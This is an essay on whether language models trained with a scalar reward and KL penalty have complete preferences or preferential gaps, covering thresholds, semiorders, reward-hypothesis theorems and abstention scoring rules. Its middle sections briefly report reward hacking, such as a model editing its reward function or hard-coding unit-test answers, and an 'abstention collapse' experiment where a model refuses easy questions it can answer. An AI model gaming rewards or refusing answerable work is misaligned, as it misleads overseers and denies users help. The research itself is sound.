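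Psychologists who study perception often use a threshold of 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty in a choice between two options. With that threshold, the optimal policy at β = 1 prefers B to C, because it picks B 84% of the time. B is therefore a sweetening of C. The policy lacks a preference between A and C, where the split is 71 to 29, and between A and B, where it is 69 to 31. Replacing C with B doesn't produce a preference for B over A, just as in the choice between law and music. By the sweetening test, the policy has gaps between A and B and between A and C.

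The finding depends on the threshold:

| A preference requires more than | Strict preferences at β = 1 | Result for the three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | B over A, A over C, B over C | Complete, with no ties |
| 69% to 71% | A over C, B over C | Complete, with A and B tied |
| 71% to 84% | B over C | Incomplete |
| 84% or higher | None | Complete, with all three tied |

At β = 0.25, the policy picks A over B 90% of the time, and it picks both A and B over C more than 99% of the time. Its preferences are therefore complete at the 75% threshold, in the order A, B, C.

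Completeness is harder to achieve than an example with three outputs suggests, because a real prompt has an enormous number of possible outputs. There is a gap if the policy prefers one output to another and a third is too close to each of them for a preference either way. A fourth output could also show that an apparent tie is a gap. With many outputs spread along the scale, any threshold above 50% will usually give some gaps, unless it is so high that the policy prefers nothing.

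So far an observer has applied the threshold to the policy's choices, but a chooser can also apply one itself. In what Ok and Tserenjigmid call the threshold Luce model, the chooser discards every option whose weight is less than a fixed fraction of the largest weight on the menu, then follows Luce's rule among the rest. One of their worked examples uses a similar rule, under which one option eliminates another if its weight is more than 1.5 times as great. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, the option with weight 4 eliminates the one with weight 2, but the option with weight 3 neither eliminates nor is eliminated by either of the others.

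Some language-model software has a sampling setting called min-p that works the same way, but on tokens rather than whole texts. Suppose we applied such a rule to the weights in our example (0.739 for A, 1.631 for B and 0.3 for C), discarding any output with less than a third of the larger weight in the pair. The system would always choose B over C, but would choose at random between A and B and between A and C. It would have preferential gaps even under the strict definition, without an observer's threshold, although it was trained with a single scalar reward and an ordinary KL penalty.

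Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the threshold Luce model fits two kinds of chooser, so choice frequencies alone can't show which kind produced them. One maximizes an incomplete preference relation and randomizes only among the options that no other option beats. The other has a complete ranking by weight, here B, A, C, and occasionally tries lower-ranked options.

### The width of a gap

From the formula for the optimum, we can calculate how large a reward difference has to be before it produces a preference. In a choice between x and y, the logarithm of the odds for x is

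log[π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

Suppose that a preference requires a probability greater than p, which means odds greater than p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β, the policy prefers x to y when

r(x) − r(y) + β·log[π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)] > β·log[p/(1 − p)]

The left-hand side is the difference between the two outputs on the scale that determines the majority order, r + β·log π_ref. The right-hand side is the same for every pair. Preferences of this kind, where one option beats another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed amount, form a semiorder. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce x and y, the fixed amount is simply the difference in reward that a preference requires:

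| Threshold | Required difference in reward | At β = 1 | At β = 0.25 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10β | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 2.94β | 2.94 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 4.60β | 4.60 | 1.15 | 0.46 |

As the threshold approaches 100%, the required difference grows without limit, which is why a definition that requires certainty ranks no outputs. For any threshold below 100%, the required difference shrinks to zero as β does, so a small enough β turns any given difference in reward into a preference. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) proves that if one output has the highest reward, the probability of every other output relative to it falls to zero as β approaches zero.

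Unequal reference probabilities change the reward advantage required. Since the reference policy makes B six times as likely as A, A needs a reward advantage of more than β·log 18, or 2.89 at β = 1, before the policy prefers it at the 75% threshold. The policy would prefer B even if B's reward were up to 0.69 lower. Differences in reference probability between whole texts can be much larger. If one answer requires fifty more tokens than another, and the reference policy would write each of them half the time, the odds against the longer answer are about 10¹⁵ to one, and it needs about 35β more reward to become equally likely.

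The policy can also rank outputs that have the same reward. In the earlier example of two correct proofs, one nine times as common as the other, the optimal policy prefers the more common proof at the 75% threshold, whatever the value of β. Training may exaggerate this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model can learn to produce one valid output much more easily than it can learn to match the whole target distribution. When the model cannot match that distribution and β is small, training therefore tends to concentrate probability on fewer and fewer valid outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues add that with weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. A model may thus reliably choose one correct answer over another with the same reward, and the threshold definition would count this as a strict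 preference.

### One blurred scale

Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe a person with limited powers of discrimination. He gave the example of a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the last, where a single quantity, sweetness, orders the whole row. On this reading, a threshold produces gaps where a person has one complete scale but can't distinguish nearby points on it.

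Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, tested choices of this kind in an experiment where the correct order was never in doubt. They showed 113 people pairs of lines on a screen and paid them more for choosing longer lines. The longer line was always 240 pixels long, the shorter one was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter, and the subjects knew that one was longer. Each person made five forced choices for each pair, or 565 choices per pair in all:

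| Difference in length | Chose the longer line |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 49.7% |
| 5 pixels | 69% |
| 7 pixels | 74% |
| 9 pixels | 80% |
| 11 pixels | 85% |
| 20 pixels | 96% |

Presumably nearly all of these subjects wanted the larger payment but couldn't always see which line would earn it, so it would be a mistake to read their random choices as a gap in their preferences. Applying the 75% threshold would lead to that mistake, because the subjects would have a preference when the lines differ by 9 pixels but not when they differ by 7. Lines of 240 and 229 pixels would count as ranked, while a line of 235 pixels would probably be unranked against both, much as A was against B and C.

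The similarity extends to the shape of the curve. Duffy and Smith report that in earlier studies of line length, Gumbel-distributed errors fitted people's choices better than normally distributed ones. Gumbel-distributed errors would also produce the optimal policy's choice probabilities.

The policy's randomness has a different source, though. People who looked at lines one pixel apart chose no better than chance, but the optimal policy responds to the reward without noise, so even the smallest difference affects its choices. If two outputs have equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.001, the policy makes the better one slightly more likely. As *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the randomness in KL-regularized training comes from the reference policy. The trained policy can be random even when one output has a clearly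 higher reward, because the KL term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. This weakens the comparison with a person who chooses X 60% of the time, since we normally assume that such a person finds X and Y about equally attractive or hard to compare.

People's random choices don't always match what they say about their preferences. In another part of Duffy and Smith's experiment, subjects could also declare themselves indifferent and let the computer flip a coin. For lines one pixel apart, where forced choices were no better than chance, subjects declared indifference only 19% of the time, and just one person in 113 did so on all five occasions. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) instead let 138 people select as many options as they liked from menus of gift cards. They selected both cards on about 16% of two-option menus. This design can reveal ties that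 a single forced choice would hide. But its incentives guarantee honest answers only from people who maximize utility, and someone who couldn't compare the cards might also select both.

Experiments with lotteries give better evidence that random choice can reflect missing preferences. Duffy and Smith describe another study by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which people saw a list of lotteries and, for each one, chose the lottery, a sure payment, or a random mixture of the two. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose the mixture at most once, because any improvement in one option should break a tie. More than 70% of the subjects chose it at least twice. Duffy and Smith regard this as possible evidence of thick indifference, meaning indifference that survives small changes in value. A gap in preferences also survives such changes in the sweetening test.

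### Several scales

Two options can remain incomparable however much one of them improves on one attribute. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example in which options have two attributes, and one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. An option with scores of (6, 1) beats one with (5, 0), but neither is comparable with (0, 5). Raising the 6 to 1,000 would not make the first option beat (0, 5), because it would still be worse on the second attribute.

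Thornley and colleagues cite mathematical results about agents with such preferences. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent incomplete preferences over lotteries by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. A gap arises when the functions rank two lotteries in opposite orders. If one function measures the first attribute and another the second, improving only the first attribute can never make their rankings match.

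When a KL-regularized policy lacks a preference because neither option reaches the probability threshold, raising one option's reward far enough always creates a preference. At β = 1 and the 75% threshold, for example, the policy lacks a preference between A and C, but raising A's reward from 2 to a little more than 2.2 would create one. If a developer added the two attributes to get a single reward, (1,000, 1) would score 1,001 and (0, 5) would score 5. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy would practically never choose (0, 5).

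A behavioural test can detect this difference without access to the reward. Suppose an agent lacks a preference between w and z, prefers y to z, and prefers x to y. If its preferences form a semiorder, it must prefer x to w. On the underlying scale, w is at most one threshold above z, while x is more than two thresholds above z, so x is more than one threshold above w. With two attributes, the agent may still lack a preference between x and w. For example, if z is (5, 0), y is (6, 1) and x is (7, 2), each option beats the one before, but the agent may still be unable to rank x against w at (0, 5).

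In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers agents trained to be neutral between a short run and a longer one in which they can collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent keeps choosing randomly between the two runs however many coins the longer one offers, so no improvement would close the gap in its preferences. Thorstad counts this against the proposal to train agents this way, since the loss in performance has no upper limit. An ordinary KL-regularized policy would not have this problem, because enough extra coins would make it choose the longer run almost every time.

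Assigning a number to each output doesn't show that a policy's preferences are complete. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) proves that, given versions of the other axioms of expected utility, an agent with incomplete preferences can have a utility function that is higher for X than for Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X. The function may also rank X above Y when the agent has no preference between them. The scale r + β·log π_ref plays the same role for the policy at the 75% threshold. It puts B above C, as the policy's preferences do, but it also places A between them, although the policy has no preference between A and either of the others.

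We could also try to find several utility functions in the randomness itself. Under the random-utility explanation of Luce's rule, we might say that the policy prefers one output to another only when every momentary ranking puts the first above the second. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that strict preference is exactly this kind of unanimity in random-utility models that have an incomplete-preference interpretation. But a Gumbel shock can be arbitrarily large, so every possible ranking of the outputs sometimes occurs. The rankings therefore don't all agree about any pair, and the policy is again indifferent among all outputs.

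### When the reward has a ceiling

The argument that a large enough reward always closes a threshold gap works only if the reward can keep rising. Many rewards can't. Automatic checks of mathematics or code, for example, often give only 0 or 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the odds of choosing one output over another are at most e to 1, a probability of about 73%. At the 75% threshold, the policy therefore has no strict preferences, even between an answer with a reward of 1 and an answer with a reward of 0.

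A perfect answer beats a worthless one only if β is below about 0.91 at the 75% threshold, or below about 0.34 at the 95% threshold. If the reward is always 0 or 1 and all reference probabilities are equal, the policy's preferences are complete whether β is above or below the relevant cutoff. Below it, every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and above it all answers tie.

Partial credit changes this. At β = 0.5, the 75% threshold requires a reward difference of about 0.55. The policy therefore prefers an answer with a reward of 1 to one with a reward of 0, but doesn't rank an answer with a reward of 0.5 against either. Even raising the worthless answer's reward to the maximum of 1 would not make the policy prefer it to the half-credit answer. Incomparable values might produce the same pattern, but this reward measures only one thing. Doubling all the rewards, or cutting β to 0.25,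 would let the policy rank all three answers.

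## The case that the reward's ordering does not settle the agent's preferences

The implicit reward, the majority order and the threshold definitions all derive preferences from a policy's probabilities on one prompt. On the third view, the completeness of the reward and the completeness of the agent's preferences are separate facts. A teacher's marks rank every essay in a class, but pupils who learn from those marks may still be unable to rank two of the essays. Similarly, on this view, we can't infer from the reward's ordering whether trained agents have preferential gaps, so someone can hold the view without believing that they do.

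### Reward as a training input

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal above everything else. He also argues that reward isn't a utility function, because it strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that recognized the trash and grabbed it, and none of this requires the robot to represent the button. A forum post, *Two notions of a goal*, similarly distinguishes a goal as a success metric from a goal as a target state. When training ends, only the agent's own choice of actions continues.

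The second claim matters more for completeness, because if reward doesn't express how good each output is, there is little reason to expect the agent's preferences to copy its ordering. In KL-regularized training, the reward minus the penalty drives each update. This difference starts at 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, which is a strict ranking, but at the optimum it is the same for all three. The developers may care about the unpenalized reward, which never changes, but that doesn't show that the agent's preferences follow its ordering.

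Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting policies for high reward doesn't have to produce policies that pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he points out, and didn't produce people who pursue genetic fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting the reward.

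Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects a policy that chooses whatever seems likely to bring reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to find the reward-seeking policy. He also thinks humans are weak evidence, because much besides reward learning shapes what people want. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an AI trained on human feedback could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater would score highest. But Steve Byrnes noted that a slight advantage in reward may not be enough, since regularization can favor the other policy. The KL penalty is one such regularizer. It favors policies close to the reference model, regardless of why that model writes as it does.

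Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods and said he hadn't analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is the usual case for a KL penalty. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he concedes that such models already have a concept of reward, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still denies that hard-coding the answers to unit tests is evidence of reward-seeking, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter replied that models like OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", and that their idea of solving it is closer to the reward than to what the user intended.

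This dispute affects completeness only indirectly. If Christiano is right that a policy picks whatever it expects to bring the most reward, then it can rank any options whose rewards it can estimate, but if Turner is right, the agent's preferences could have a different structure from the reward's. Suppose that a reward adds an answer's accuracy to its brevity, and that in every training prompt the more accurate answers are also shorter. One agent adds the two qualities, as the reward does, while another ranks an answer higher only if it is better on both. Both agents can earn the same reward throughout training, and their preferences differ only when a new prompt has a more accurate answer that is longer. The reward function ranks the answers to that prompt too, but training never used that ranking. Thornley and colleagues try to create gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose with DReST,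 a scalar reward designed to train agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths.

### What the representation theorems prove

Some theorems in reinforcement learning do connect reward with complete preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine Richard Sutton's proposal that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. They represent a goal as a preference relation over lotteries on histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and ask which relations a reward can express. Four of their five axioms are those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity requires that, if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step t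 to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

They prove that a preference relation satisfies all five if and only if there is a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the utility of a history with t put in front of it is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

and the relation ranks lotteries by their expected utility. As an example of the gaps that completeness rules out, they mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which may be incomparable.

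Since the theorem is an "if and only if", every reward and discount function of this kind also defines a complete preference relation. But that relation ranks policies by the histories they produce and isn't a preference that the policies themselves hold. The theorem also doesn't depend on how the policies were trained. Bowling and colleagues discuss the common case in which a designer has the goal and a separate agent learns from the reward. In that case, the axioms apply to the designer's preferences. When they consider the objection that real people are irrational, they also distinguish expressing a goal from the behavior that emerges in pursuit of it.

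Applying the theorem to the trained agent's own preferences instead would not show that they are complete. If they met all five axioms, some reward function would express them. But completeness is one of those axioms, so we would need to know that the preferences were complete before using the theorem.

The theorem also implies that the reward r does not fully express what developers optimize in KL-regularized training. The objective J ranks some lotteries over outputs above every output they contain. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over outputs has an expected value that ranks lotteries as J does. Even if an agent acquired its developers' objective, then, it wouldn't have the preferences that r expresses.

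Bowling and colleagues use an example from Abel and colleagues in which an agent starts in one of two states and, if it takes a certain action there, never reaches the other. Two policies that take that action but would behave differently in the unvisited state produce the same histories, so no reward function can favor one over the other. A KL penalty averaged over the states that a policy visits can't either. The agent's preferences among the options in the unvisited state therefore depend on choices that neither the reward nor the penalty constrained.

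None of this refutes the argument from the implicit reward, which doesn't rely on a representation theorem. Bowling and colleagues' result shows only that we can't conclude that reward-trained agents have complete preferences just because rewards express them.

### Incomplete values behind a complete reward

A scalar reward can also rank every output when the people whose values it represents can't. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize representing human values with a utility or reward function, partly because this assumes complete preferences. They argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning people have no common scale on which to trade them off. The alternatives they list include utilities that assign each option several numbers or a range of numbers.

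Suppose that someone's utility for a career in law ranges from 5 to 9, and for music from 4 to 8. They prefer one of these careers to the other only if its whole range lies above the other's. The ranges overlap, so they have no preference. Between two legal careers that differ only in salary, they prefer the better-paid one. If a raise moves the law range to 5.5–9.5, they prefer the new legal career to the old one, but its range still overlaps with music's, so they have a gap by the sweetening test. Replacing each range with its midpoint removes the gap, because law then has a utility of 7 and music 6.

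Fitting a reward to people's choices does much the same thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers most often use a Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of a "rationality parameter" times its expected utility. The KL-regularized optimum with a uniform reference policy has the same formula, with 1/β as the rationality parameter. If people choose law over music 55% of the time and the parameter is set to 1, the fitted utility of law is about 0.2 higher. The result would be the same whether people slightly preferred law or couldn't compare the two and picked almost at random.

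Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning rewards from people is suitable only for narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to put their values on one scale. They also argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. These arguments concern what developers should aim for, so they don't show that training with a scalar reward produces such a system. But they make it harder to argue that the agent learned the reward's completeness from people, who may never have had complete preferences.

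### Comparing outputs to different prompts

Even when a reward assigns a number to every output, some comparisons between those numbers may be meaningless. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the scores in a Bradley–Terry model are fixed only up to an additive constant. If enough comparisons link all the items, they share one constant, which doesn't affect their order. But if raters compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, and so provides no basis for comparing a poem's utility with a program's.

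To extend the earlier example of a bakery name and a proof, suppose that each prompt has two possible outputs with equal reference probabilities, and that β = 1:

| Output | Reward | Reward after adding 5 to proofs | Reward after subtracting 5 from proofs | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 3 | 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Second name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12% |
| Short proof | 2 | 7 | −3 | 88% |
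| Long proof | 0 | 5 | −5 | 12% |

The original rewards rank the short proof between the two names. Adding 5 to the rewards of both proofs ranks them above both names, and subtracting 5 ranks them below. All three reward functions make the same predictions about raters who compare answers to the same prompt, and they lead to the same policy. If the policy inherited the ordering of all four outputs, it would have to inherit three conflicting orderings.

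One remedy is to collect comparisons between prompts. *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats same-prompt comparisons as a special case of cross-prompt ones, and argues that cross-prompt comparisons improve expected annotation quality because the items tend to differ more. Such data could give a developer good grounds for scoring the short proof above the first name. But the policy still wouldn't learn this ordering from the KL-regularized objective. The objective averages over prompts, so adding a constant to one prompt's rewards raises every policy's score by the same amount. This is true even if the network is too small to reach the optimum on every prompt.

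If a single prompt instead lets the agent choose between naming the bakery and writing the proof, both are outputs to that prompt, so the reward compares them and training can make one more likely. A developer who wants the agent to have complete preferences over a mixed set of tasks would need to include such choices in training. Without them, an agent could have a complete ordering of names and a complete ordering of proofs but no preference between a name and a proof.

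### Outputs and outcomes

Preferences over texts or actions also differ from preferences over their results. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with people comparing short stretches of a robot's movement on a grid. Trajectory A moves left for a reward of −1, and trajectory B takes a different route for a reward of −2. Two people who both want the robot to reach a treasure quickly can prefer different trajectories because they hold different beliefs about the grid. One who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right near the treasure, prefers A.

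Their proposed model of such choices adds the rewards so far to the person's estimate of the rewards still to come. Suppose both people expect another 8 after B, for a total of 6. The person who expects wrapping might expect another 9 after A, for a total of 8, while the other expects no further reward and gives A a total of −1. The two people then rank A and B in opposite orders under the same reward function.

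A language model's ordering of outputs to a prompt could combine goals and beliefs in the same way. The ordering may also have little to do with outcomes. A model might rank every text it could write about a journey by how clear the text is, and still lack a preference between arriving early and traveling cheaply. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, preferences between partial trajectories determine preferences between lotteries over complete futures. But one of those axioms is that some reward function expresses the preferences over futures, so the proof again assumes completeness over outcomes.

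### Writing A and choosing A

We got the majority order by discarding every C, which left a menu of A and B. A developer could build the same menu into the software by blocking every output except A and B. But we usually offer a choice by asking a question. Like the earlier question about the coin, "A or B?" is a new prompt with its own reference probabilities and rewards.

Suppose that the reference model tends to pick whichever option comes first in the question, and does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward for answering "A" is one unit higher than the reward for answering "B", just as the reward for writing A is one unit higher than for writing B. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds for A by e in every case:

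| What the model does | Reference odds, A to B | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes A or B in response to the original prompt | 1 to 6 | 31% |
| Answers "A or B?" | 4 to 1 | 92% |
| Answers "B or A?" | 1 to 4 | 40% |

The policy is exactly optimal on all three prompts. On one, it usually writes B. On the other two, which are versions of the same question, it usually names the option mentioned first. With a 75% threshold for preference, it prefers A when the question mentions A first and has no preference when the question mentions B first.

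The log-ratio puts A one unit above B in every row, so someone who favors the implicit reward can reply that the preference is consistent. But the rows agree because the example assumes that the rewards match across the prompts, and they might not. Different people may score the answers to the question, or the raters may like an answer for its tone. If they gave "B" the extra unit instead, the implicit reward would rank A above B as a text and B above A as an answer to the question. If training never included the question, the answer would depend on how learning from other prompts generalized.

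Researchers often assume that a single utility function lies behind both a person's actions and her direct comparisons between options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers first used the Boltzmann model for goal-directed actions and now also use it for direct comparisons. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for a person who will eat whichever dish she names. It is less secure for a language model whose answer to "A or B?" may have no further consequences. If the software carries out whichever option the model names, the answer becomes an action and we have a better reason to count it as a choice, although the order of the options could still affect it.

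### Deciding which choices to observe

A critic could object that this makes claims about an agent's preferences nearly untestable, since neither the reward nor the model's text, including its answers to direct questions, settles what the agent prefers. Turner acknowledges in his follow-up that we have no reliable way to test why an AI took an action, because different motives can produce the same behavior. Even when a model's written reasoning mentions reward, the model might be using the word loosely or repeating a pattern from its training text. The problem also arises with people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

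But if we define preferences by choices, we can establish completeness without identifying a motive. We need to know what the agent would choose from each pair of options in a stated domain. Turner's original essay defines a reward optimizer partly by a choice that an experimenter can offer the agent. An agent counts as one if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward.

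The same approach works for A and B. An experimenter would fix the sampling settings, let the model's answer determine which option the system carries out, and ask the question many times in both orders. In the example, A's share would average 66% across the two orders, and the difference between 92% and 40% would show the effect of order. If the model showed no reliable preference, the experimenter could then apply the sweetening test by improving A slightly and asking again.

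This reply lets anyone who dislikes the result say that the questions were the wrong prompts, so the experimenter has to choose the domain, wording and threshold before looking at the answers. Different reasonable wordings may still give different results. We would then have to say that the agent prefers A to B when answering one kind of question and lacks a preference when answering another, and there might be no further fact about which it prefers overall.

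## Whether abstaining, hedging or deferring reveals a preferential gap

When a user asks a model to choose between A and B, the model may instead abstain by declining to answer, hedge by giving a mixed or qualified answer, or defer by asking someone else to decide. People often do these things when they can't rank their options, so the same behaviour in a model can look like evidence of a preferential gap.

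"I don't know", "probably A, possibly B" and "you choose" are also outputs, and a scalar reward gives each of them a number. A model that abstains may rank abstaining above both A and B. Its abstention doesn't show how it ranks A against B, and the gap would have to be between those two.

### How often an optimal policy abstains

Suppose a grader gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and the model's answers are right 40% of the time. Answering scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so abstaining scores 0.2 higher. If the reference model abstains 2% of the time, the odds of abstaining start at 2 to 98, and KL-regularized training multiplies them by exp(0.2/β). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same log-odds formula as before for a choice between answering and abstaining.

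| β | Optimum abstains, if the reference model abstains 2% of the time | Optimum abstains, if it abstains 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The reward for abstaining is 0.2 higher than the reward for answering throughout the table. Yet an observer might think that a model that abstains 53% of the time is undecided and that one that abstains 13% of the time prefers to answer. With a 75% threshold for preference, the policy in the second column prefers answering at β = 0.1, has no preference at β = 0.05, and prefers abstaining below about β = 0.04. Most of the difference between the two columns comes from how often the reference model abstained before training.

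The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If training repeated one question with a fixed answer, the model could learn the answer. At β = 0.1 the optimum would then multiply the odds of the right answer against abstaining by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and would abstain about twice in a million tries. The 13% figure applies to a large group of questions that the model can't distinguish from one another, where it can adjust how often it answers but can't pick out the correct answers.

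### Scoring rules for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because common tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

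"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%.

Developers have tried several other rules in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and treats the reward for abstaining as an adjustable setting. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, first estimates a model's chance p of answering each question correctly. It then gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p for abstaining, minus a penalty that it adjusts from batch to batch if the model refuses too much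 or too little. For the 40% case, a reference model that abstains 2% of the time and β = 0.1, these rules give:

| Rule | Abstaining ranks higher if the chance of being right is below | Advantage of abstaining at 40% | Optimum abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, anything else 0 | never | −0.4 | 0.04% |
| Right 1, wrong −1, abstain −0.4 | 30% | −0.2 | 0.3% |
| Right 1, wrong −1, abstain 0 | 50% | 0.2 | 13% |
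| Right 1, wrong 0, abstain 1 − p (before the batch penalty) | 50% | 0.2 | 13% |
| Right 1, wrong −3, abstain 0 (a 75% target) | 75% | 1.4 | over 99.9% |

All five rules rank answering against abstaining, and the model's knowledge is equally limited under each. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with difficulty, from +1 when every attempt fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. Linear interpolation would give a reward of 0.2 in the 40% case, which doubles the advantage of abstaining and raises the optimal policy's abstention rate from 13% to 53%. The model should still abstain only when its confidence is below 50%.

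Experiments with real models agree that the scoring rule matters a great deal. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a KL penalty on questions of fact. One version of the reward gave −1 both for wrong answers and for abstaining, and the other gave 0 for abstaining. Averaged over four benchmarks on which the model could consult retrieved documents, the results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct were:

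| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The simpler explanation for the difference in abstention is that the two rewards ranked "I don't know" differently. If abstaining showed that the model couldn't rank its possible answers, we would have to say that one reward had removed nearly all its preferential gaps and the other had added many.

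### Refusing when the reward favours an answer

A high rate of abstention can also result from a failure of training. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, models can fall into "abstention collapse". The training method compares several responses to the same question, so once all of them are abstentions, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing more.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to begin each response with either an answer token or a refusal token, so they could measure its probability of answering from the first token. On 500 easy questions not used in training, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions,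 the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that the questions share a network, so learning to refuse hard questions also lowers the probability p of answering easy ones. As p approaches zero, the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty both shrink in proportion to p(1 − p), so neither brings the model back quickly. In a control run with the KL penalty but no reward signal on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then began answering again more than 6,000 steps later.

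The reward ranked answering above refusing on most of those easy questions, but the model almost always refused. If preference is defined as reliable choice, the model had come to prefer refusing. This reverses the reward's ranking but isn't a preferential gap. The experiments used models from one family and a mixture of questions chosen to cause a collapse, so we can't infer from them how common such collapses are. Che and colleagues think Wei and colleagues may have avoided a collapse because they trained on questions for which always answering wasn't a losing strategy.

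### Hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. A hedge differs from the randomness of a KL-regularized policy because it mentions both A and B in one response, which a grader can reward directly. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time gives only one answer in each response.

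Suppose the right answer is one of two cities. Naming the right one scores +1, naming the wrong one scores −1, and naming both scores 0.3. If each city is equally likely, naming either one alone scores 0 on average, so the hedge of naming both ranks first. If new evidence raises the first city's chance to 60%, naming it alone averages 0.2, while naming the second alone averages −0.2. The hedge remains first until one city's chance passes 65%.

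The ranking here is complete, with the hedge first, the first city second and the other city last. The behavior could easily be mistaken for a preferential gap because the model still hedges after one option has improved, just as the person choosing between law and music doesn't take up law after a small raise. To apply the sweetening test to the two cities, an experimenter has to remove the hedge from the options.

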